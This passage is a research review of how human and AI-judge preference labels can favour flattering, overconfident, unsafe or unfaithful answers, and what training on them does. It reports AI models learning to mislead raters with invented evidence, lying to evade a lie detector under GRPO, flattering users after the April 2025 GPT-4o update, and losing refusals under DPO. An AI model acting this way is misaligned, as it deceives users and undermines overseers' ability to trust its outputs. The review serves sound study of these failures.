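People like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative answers, then fell for openly sycophantic ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) similarly reports that people respond well to an assistant's excitement but not to its obsequiousness. Raters may therefore be more likely to choose a warm answer that goes along with a mistake than a servile one.

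Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to put accuracy first, 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than users of the other versions found theirs.

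This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. The policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, have no correct answer, so nobody chose a false statement over a true one. The participants may have disliked a blunter manner.

### Confident answers with false facts

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, or no instruction about style. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

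| Style | False facts: crowdworkers | False facts: researchers | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found false facts about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The researchers' figures are rough because the 300 answers cover five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each rate comes from at most about 60 answers. A rate of 24.6% is about 14 answers.

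A separate group of people rated assertiveness, and their ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The cautious instruction also produced the lowest-rated answers, which suggests that tone has some effect beyond any tendency of good answers to sound more assured. Cautious answers tended to be shorter too, so they may have been rated lower partly for saying less. A developer who turned these quality scores into preference pairs would tend to mark the assertive answer as chosen, even though it contained more false facts.

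### Dislike of expressed uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines hedges, such as "I think it's", in the four datasets used to train an open reward model, including HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarisation data. Hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers that expressed certainty. But plain answers also won 9% more often than those that expressed certainty, so the annotators disliked hedging but didn't especially like certainty.

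This seems to conflict with the finding of Findeis and colleagues that LMArena voters favour confident statements. A trivia experiment in the same 2024 paper may explain why. Its 25 participants could rely on an assistant's answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, as often as on statements like "I'm certain it's", and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. If plain statements already sound confident, the "more confident" answer may often just be the one without hedges.

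Removing a hedge makes an answer less honest only if the model was unsure, and the researchers didn't check which hedges in the preference data were justified. When they tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. A rater who avoids hedged answers will therefore often choose the more accurate one. The choice conflicts with honesty when both answers are guesses and the rater picks the one without a hedge.

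The reward model penalised hedging much more heavily than the annotators had. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that the plain version would win more than 99% of comparisons. The researchers used short artificial phrases for this test, so the gap may be smaller for full answers.

### Citations and unfaithful summaries

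*Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on answers from models that search the web and cite what they find. The researchers sorted citations by whether the cited page supports the claim, is irrelevant to it or contradicts it, then estimated how each kind affects votes. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters seem to reward citations without checking them, although answers with many citations may also be better in other ways.

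*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of automated judges, cites earlier controlled tests in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges.

For summaries, the best evidence is the second half of the table from Hosking and colleagues. Requests for a summary included the article, so the people marking errors had it in front of them. Across all three tasks, they still reported misstatements in only 2.6% of assertive answers, against 19.3% by the researchers' count. People do give some weight to invention, since *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) lists hallucinated facts among the factors that influence human preferences. But none of these studies tested whether people would choose a faithful summary over the same summary with one invented sentence added. That experiment would be cheap and would test the flood-barrier example most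 directly.

### Whether AI judges share these faults

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave people and models the same pairs of answers. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as flattery, padding, jargon or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the result without that feature, so that both versions were rewrites. They used 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people voted on each pair.

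People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Four reward models were closer to people on sycophancy, but their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

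These pairs mostly test tone. In the published example of sycophancy, the rewritten answer praises the user for asking about exercise but gives no false information about it. The result shows that AI judges favour flattery more than people do, but not that they prefer false answers. Sharma and colleagues reported more direct evidence in 2023. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive defence of the misconception to an explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the defence to an unexplained denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, but the defence also had far more content than the denial.

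#### Length and formatting

In LMArena conversations, style influences both people and AI judges, though not equally. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that the site's ranking of models changed after controlling for length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven LLM judges with the human voters. Judges and voters differed mainly on length, engagement, bold text and sentiment. The difference for length was nearly four times as large for GPT-4.1 nano as for GPT-4.1, so a bias measured in one judge may be much stronger or weaker in another.

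*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five LLM judges favoured markdown by 17 to 40 points more than human readers did. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the comparison used only 30 pairs and two readers, one of whom was the paper's first author.

#### Refusals and correctness

Unlike LMArena voters, AI judges tend to err in favor of refusals. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) measured how much an answer gains by fulfilling a sensitive request. The gain was about four percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged than when people did, while the other models were closer to people. Labels from a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would contain slightly fewer pairs in which a correct refusal loses, and perhaps more in which a needless refusal wins.

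AI judges can usually recognise a wrong answer when that is their only task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges that classified answers only by accuracy were right 96.5% of the time on average across 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale. More detailed prompts hardly changed the judges' accuracy but lowered the paper's measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%.

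An added explanation can change even a judgement of correctness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding an explanation changed the judges' verdicts while the image, question and answer stayed the same. Ordinary plausible explanations had about as much effect as deliberate persuasion.

### Losses missed and losses accepted

Few of the experiments on people asked raters whether they had noticed the flaw in the answer they chose. This section therefore sorts these experiments based on how visible the flaw was and any reasons the raters gave.

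| What people favour | Likely explanation | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive answers with false facts | Missed | Crowdworkers reported few of the errors |
| Persuasive defences of misconceptions | Missed | Choices got worse as the falsehood became harder to recognise |
| Irrelevant citations | Missed | Noticing the problem requires opening the page |
| Sycophantic assistants | Partly accepted | People cited feeling understood, not better advice |
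| Unsafe answers over refusals on LMArena | Accepted | A refusal is obvious to the voter |
| Plain answers over hedged ones | Unclear | The hedge is visible, but whether it is justified is not |

A cleaner test would point out the error and see whether the rater changes their choice. Hosking and colleagues came close to this by collecting overall scores from two groups, only one of which had first gone through a list of possible errors. That group's scores tracked the errors more closely, which suggests that the other group had missed some of them. But the list may also have convinced people that errors matter, which would change how much weight they gave errors as well as whether they noticed them.

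Disagreements between annotators show the same ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues sampled disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and classified the causes of each disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
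| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about refusals, mostly in MultiPref. The researchers suggest that disputes over errors arise because some annotators miss an error and others see it but think it matters less. Their data don't separate these two explanations.

### Time, expertise and sources

Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors. They may have had too little time. They earned £0.60 per pair at a typical rate of over £13 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes to read two answers and check them for seven kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues didn't allow any checking, so their results can't show how much it would have helped.

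Neither these experiments nor Wen and colleagues' study of raters under time pressure compared short and long deadlines. More time would probably help people notice when an answer is less honest, safe or faithful, but it should have little effect on voters who want the unsafe answer.

Expertise seems to help most when the expert has to check specific points. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes AI systems that wrote judgments for a Polish legal qualifying exam. The judgments were so polished that the jury at first thought them legally valid, but in detailed marking every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. This was only a few systems and one exam, but a jury asked for a quick overall preference might well have chosen one of these judgments. Experts can also be swayed by style, as the clinicians' preference for longer answers shows.

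People also learn from feedback. In another version of the trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants found out after each of 50 questions whether they were right. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, they learned to use the hedges and made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Their accuracy in the remaining rounds was only 86%, even though the assistant's tone had become reliable again.

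## Training experiments: what these pairs do to a model

Raters sometimes choose the less honest or less safe answer, but their choices alone don't show what a model will learn from them. The cleanest test would be to train the same model on two datasets that differ only in the pairs with such choices. Most published experiments instead compare a model before and after training, or compare models trained on different datasets. Those datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so something other than the labels could cause a bad result.

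### Training on LMArena votes

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same starting model, TÜLU 2 13B, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. This open chat model had been trained on example answers but not yet on preference pairs. The table shows some of the results (higher scores are better).

| Training data | Pairs | Safety | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
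|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| LMArena, 2023 release | 20,465 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| LMArena, 2024 release | 34,269 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 92.1 | 67.6 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, average of value ratings | 60,908 | 91.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

No other dataset brought the safety score below 89. Ivison and colleagues suggest that LMArena's voters generally prefer more toxic answers. This fits the audit by Movva and colleagues, in which reversing 1,000 votes against refusals made a reward model much better at safety questions.

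The safety score averages two tests. One prompts the model to write hateful text about particular groups. The other measures how well it refuses 200 unsafe requests while answering 250 safe ones. A lower average could mean more hateful text, fewer refusals of unsafe requests or more refusals of safe ones. The last is unlikely here, given how much LMArena voters dislike refusals.

This is still a comparison of whole datasets. The two UltraFeedback rows come closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because they use the same prompts and answers and differ in how the developer picks the chosen answer. Averaging the value ratings raised truthfulness by 1.7 points and left safety almost unchanged, but part of the gain may come from avoiding the faulty overall scores that Argilla found.

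The researchers also trained the model on the 2023 LMArena votes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model. Safety fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as under DPO, so the damage from the same votes can depend on the training method.

### Five measures before and after training on HH-RLHF

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, followed four small models through each stage of training on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The models were Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the chosen answers, without using the rejected ones. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

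The changes in the table are averages over the four models, from before supervised fine-tuning to after PPO or DPO.

| Measure | What the test asks of the model | Overall change | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to draw out toxic text | No clear change | – |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
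| Ethics | Say whether 983 wrong actions are wrong | Missed wrongs down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Every stage helped |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to questions that invite misconceptions | Accuracy down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Keep a detail secret when the user asks for it | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |

The models got worse on stereotypes and truthfulness mainly while learning to imitate the chosen answers, a stage that involves no comparison between answers. The labels still decide which answers the model imitates, but imitation can do harm even when a label is right, because the chosen answer can be better than the rejected one and still be bad. For example, a toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones, so the labels generally favoured less toxic answers. Toxicity still rose slightly during imitation,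 then fell when the models learned from comparisons, although both changes were within the margin of error.

The stereotype and ethics results may also have a common cause. "Yes" is always the bad answer in the stereotype test and always the right one in the ethics test, so a model that had only become more likely to say yes would look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in stereotyping to a habit of agreeing with users.

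Privacy is the only clear loss that came mainly from comparisons. In this test, the user gives the model personal details, says they are private and then asks for them. The researchers suggest that comparisons on helpfulness make a model more likely to comply with the latest request. That would be a case of contradicting pairs causing harm, but the researchers didn't check whether chosen answers in HH-RLHF disclose more personal information than rejected ones.

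#### Tracing the changes to training pairs

Li and colleagues used influence functions to find out which data caused these changes. These functions estimate how a model's loss on a set of test answers would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then turned the estimates into contribution scores between −1 and 1, where a positive score means the example pushed the model in the direction it actually moved.

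For the two larger models, the average scores ranged from −0.018 to 0.124. The researchers say a low average usually means that a few examples account for most of the change. That would fit the theoretical point that clustered contradictions do the most harm.

They also picked some pairs that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched their expectations. In one pair, a user asks how to steal an identity. The chosen answer recommends malware, and the rejected one asks how the user plans to do it. Removing such pairs and retraining would have tested the estimates directly, but the researchers didn't do this. For PPO, they could apply the method only to the reward model, not to the language model.

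### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made answers more persuasive but no more correct. Their study had three set-ups, two with questions about a long story and one with programming problems. The table shows how people's approval of the answers changed.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
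|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on LMArena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on human judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that passed the raters' own tests but were harder to read. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models were correct more often and misled people far less. The flawed reward was therefore a cause of the problem, but the researchers didn't trace it to contradicting pairs, and the programming reward didn't use pairs.

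The story experiments have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories average about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. Wen and colleagues told them that the restriction was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had the full story either. But those judges had other help, and the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

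Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up with the LMArena reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

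They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the improved model might still be unusually persuasive when it is wrong. The programming result also stands for now, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too.

In the terms used for pairs, the original story reward was close to uninformative about correctness, so the model could improve its score only by being persuasive. This could also happen in ordinary training whenever raters can't check an answer, though the effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment.

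### Longer answers and more false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, argue that commonly used rewards favour long, detailed answers and so encourage false claims. Length alone explains some of the increase, because a model that gets a fixed share of its facts wrong will make twice as many errors in an answer that is twice as long.

Their pilot study shows that more accurate chosen answers don't necessarily help. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies from memory, and then with retrieved documents, which made the biographies much more accurate. They trained new versions of the model on these texts and had them write from memory. FActScore, an automatic measure, estimates the percentage of a text's facts that are correct.

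| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate over less accurate biographies from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

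In the last row, the chosen answers were on average far more accurate than the rejected ones, yet the model became much less accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to chosen biographies that contained facts that were new to the model. Training made it write in similar detail, and it made up what it was missing. Its biographies contained about 48 claims each, compared with 37 for the fine-tuned version. A contradiction rate for factual accuracy would not have predicted the drop, because most of the labels were presumably right.

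The full method, tested on Llama 2 70B, adds pairs ranked by a separate factuality score. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than one given standard training and followed instructions about as well, winning 51.2% of comparisons. But the method also changes the fine-tuning stage, so the gain doesn't measure how much harm the less accurate chosen answers had done.

### Labels that a reward model doesn't learn

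Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined how well a reward model matches the labels it learned from. They compared a small public reward model before and after its training on HH-RLHF. The model scored the chosen answer higher in 57% of the 160,800 pairs before this training and in 74% after. It still scored the rejected answer higher in the other 26%, which the researchers call "alignment resistance".

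They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It labeled 73% of pairs as showing no difference, so the agreement rates below cover only the other 27%.

| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed before, agreed after | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
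| Agreed before, disagreed after | 8% | 47% |

If the better answer always led by one point, even a perfect reward model would disagree with 27% of the labels, so disagreement with a quarter of them isn't necessarily high. But the disagreements in HH-RLHF aren't purely random. They were more common when the rejected answer was harmless or the chosen one was sexually explicit.

The reward model probably learned the pattern in most of the data and applied it to the exceptions. Before training on HH-RLHF, it scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The model therefore did not learn the ranking given by some of the contradicting labels, although those labels may have reduced the margin by which it favored the harmless answer. This depends on the bad labels being exceptions. On LMArena, where votes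 against refusals are the norm, the reward model learned them well.

Fitting the labels doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but the answers it wrote didn't change, even on four prompts from the training data. Training on contradicting pairs could presumably fail to change behaviour in the same way, so training accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the pairs did.

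### How DPO can turn refusals into compliance

Safety can get worse even when no label favours an unsafe answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied an effect they call likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the *chosen* answer less likely.

This is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 60% and the rejected answer 30%, and training lowers these to 30% and 3%. The chosen answer goes from twice to ten times as likely as the rejected one, so with β = 1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18. Meanwhile, the probability of all other answers rises from 10% to 67%, and the loss does not constrain their content.

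To see where the probability goes, the researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

This happens because of how a model chooses words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives high scores to words whose vectors line up with its current internal state. DPO shifts that state towards the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, so whatever the two words have in common largely cancels out.

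In a simplified example, each word's vector has two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), a step towards less negative and less emphatic words. The dot product of this step with each word's vector shows how that word's score changes: −4 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises. This example leaves out the changes that training makes to the word vectors themselves, and those changes favour the chosen word.

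For longer answers, the internal states at every word matter as well. Razin and colleagues combine them into a score of how similar the model finds the two answers:

CHES = (sum of chosen states) · (sum of rejected states) − ‖sum of chosen states‖²

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen answers fell more for groups with higher CHES scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the effect.

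#### Pairs of refusals

The researchers then tried to make two chat models safer. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. The researchers always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied, and they used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
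| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The pairs were constructed so that the contradiction rate for refusing was zero, apart from any mistakes by the model that classified the answers. Most pairs were uninformative about whether to refuse, and training the model to prefer one refusal to another worked much like training it to prefer "No" to "Never".

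Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised them, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The pairs with the highest scores tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers.

Likelihood displacement could therefore explain some of the damage from DPO training on LMArena votes. It can't easily explain all of it, because PPO doesn't use the DPO loss and still lowered the safety score by 12.4 points. DPO training on HH-RLHF slightly raised the safety score, so the effect doesn't make models less safe with every dataset. A developer can check for likelihood displacement by tracking the probability of the chosen answers during training.

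DPO can also rank answers wrongly when every label is correct but some pairs are compared far more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0, and a very simple model that can't adjust each answer's probability independently. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO made the best answer the most likely, at 48%. With 50 comparisons between the two worse answers and five of each of the other two pairs, the best answer became the least likely, at 21%. Large language models are far more flexible, so the example shows that such reversals are possible but not that they are common.

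### Varying the share of contradicting pairs

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) comes closest to varying the contradiction rate for honesty. In its experiments, a lie detector helps determine the labels, and a deceptive answer that the detector misses can become the chosen one. The labels favoured lies 5% of the time with a perfect detector and up to 73% with worse ones.

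Models trained with DPO lied about as often as the labels favoured lies. The researchers also used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards. Models trained with GRPO overwhelmingly lied when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Generating several answers per prompt probably made it easier to learn which lies the detector would miss. The GRPO result matches the theory that strong optimisation can turn a modest bias in the labels into nearly uniform behaviour.

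A weaker detector changes which lies become chosen answers as well as how many, so these results can't isolate the effect of the share of such pairs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) has a useful design for controlling this. One group of models is trained on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen answer always corrects a user's mistake or confirms a correct belief. A control group gets the same prompts with the chosen and rejected answers shuffled at random. In effect, this compares contradiction rates of zero and about 50%, but two points can't show how the harm grows between them.

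A fuller experiment could use summaries like those of the flood-barrier report. Each document would have a faithful summary and a livelier one with an invented sentence. The researchers would use the same texts in every run and mark the livelier summary as chosen in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of pairs. In one version they would scatter these labels at random, and in another they would concentrate them on one subject, such as costs.

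At a contradiction rate of 10%, the theory predicts that the faithful summary would stay about 2.2 points ahead everywhere if the contradictory labels were scattered across the data. If the same labels were all about costs, and costs made up a tenth of the data, the model should learn to invent costs.

Several controls would help to rule out the other explanations:

- Reversing the same number of labels on pairs of equally faithful summaries would show how much damage comes from noisy labels in general.
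- Training some models only to imitate the chosen summaries would separate the effect of copying from that of comparison. This matters because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen answer largely determines how well DPO works, while swapping in a different rejected answer gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points.
- Running both DPO and PPO, and tracking the probability of the chosen summaries, would reveal likelihood displacement.

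Researchers would mainly measure the share of new summaries that contain an invented sentence. They could then repeat the test with contradictions that real annotators produced, removing those pairs from one copy of the dataset and the same number of random pairs from another. SafeDPO, which reverses the label when an unsafe answer was preferred to a safe one, provides a related comparison for safety.

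## What developers' own records show

Most of the training experiments used small models and public data. Developers' papers and incident reports describe models that many people used. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because a company preparing a release usually changes several things at once and publishes only some of the details.

### InstructGPT's two sets of priorities

The training rule for InstructGPT put helpfulness first, while the evaluation instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce only the evaluation instructions and describe the training rule in one sentence.

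The two rules can give the same pair opposite labels. Of the two flood-barrier summaries, A scores 5 for helpfulness and B scores 3, so A wins under the training rule. B should win under the evaluation rule, unless the labeler decides that A is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful.

Read strictly, the training rule is noncompensatory, with helpfulness as the critical value, so even the smallest gain in helpfulness would justify any loss of truthfulness. A labeler who followed the rule correctly would produce a contradicting pair whenever the more helpful answer was also the less truthful one. In practice, labelers probably applied the rule more loosely.

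OpenAI chose this order because putting harmlessness first would have meant training the model to refuse some requests, and the researchers worried that it would refuse innocuous ones too. They also thought the right level of caution depended on the application.

Before ranking the answers, labelers marked each one yes or no on questions such as whether it gave harmful advice. The paper doesn't report how often the higher-ranked answer had a fault that the lower-ranked one lacked, though OpenAI could have counted this if it kept the marks for the training data.

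Despite the training rule, InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, the model it started from. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Labelers may well have regarded an invented fact as unhelpful, so helpfulness and truthfulness would seldom have conflicted on these tasks. InstructGPT had also learned from answers written by people, which could explain part of the gain.

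InstructGPT did worse where helpfulness and harmlessness clearly conflict. When researchers asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is how readily it follows harmful instructions. The training rule would encourage this, but so would training the model to follow instructions of any kind, and Ouyang and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

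OpenAI also told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and its researchers suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Annotators for other datasets tended to rate hedged answers lower, so written instructions may be able to reverse that preference.

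### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of the detail.

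OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

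#### How thumbs differ from preference pairs

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it can't form a contradicting pair by itself. Users who give these ratings are also judging replies to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expected the bias towards agreement to be strongest.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can still lead to the same ranking as contradicting pairs. Suppose 80% of ratings on flattering answers are thumbs-up, compared with 70% on frank ones. If the reward is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, flattering answers score 0.54 higher. Preference pairs would produce the same gap if annotators chose the flattering answer over the frank one 63% of the time.

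A signal like this can do harm even when a better one counteracts it. Suppose the primary signal scores frank answers 1 point higher than flattering ones. If the two signals have equal weight, frank answers lead by only 0.23 points, and flattering answers score higher once the primary signal's weight falls below 35%. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights, how it turned thumbs into a reward or what the primary signal consists of. The primary signal may have come from preference pairs, in which case those pairs were limiting sycophancy.

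OpenAI does collect side-by-side preferences from ChatGPT users, but it mentions them only as a way to test a new model before launch.

#### What the tests showed before launch

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and several were concerned about its change in tone. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release.

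OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision resembles a contradicting pair, except that the choice was between two versions of a model rather than two answers. The version that users preferred overall was worse on one value, a problem that the specialists had noticed but that did not show up in the metrics.

A New York Times report, syndicated in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests the warning was more specific. Four employees said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts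 could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, adds that managers approved the release to prioritise engagement.

#### The rollback and the promised changes

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so the April changes can't fully explain it.

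OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception or hallucination block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to try an early-testing phase with volunteers. For training, it said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That may help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it will help less with false beliefs that users never discover, because those users can stay satisfied indefinitely.

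The episode shows that a model trained with a reward favouring agreeable answers can pass a major developer's tests and reach the public. It can't show whether contradicting pairs caused any of the sycophancy, or how much. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the thumbs signal, and again with any contradicting pairs relabelled. Neither account reports such an experiment.

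### Models tuned to win votes

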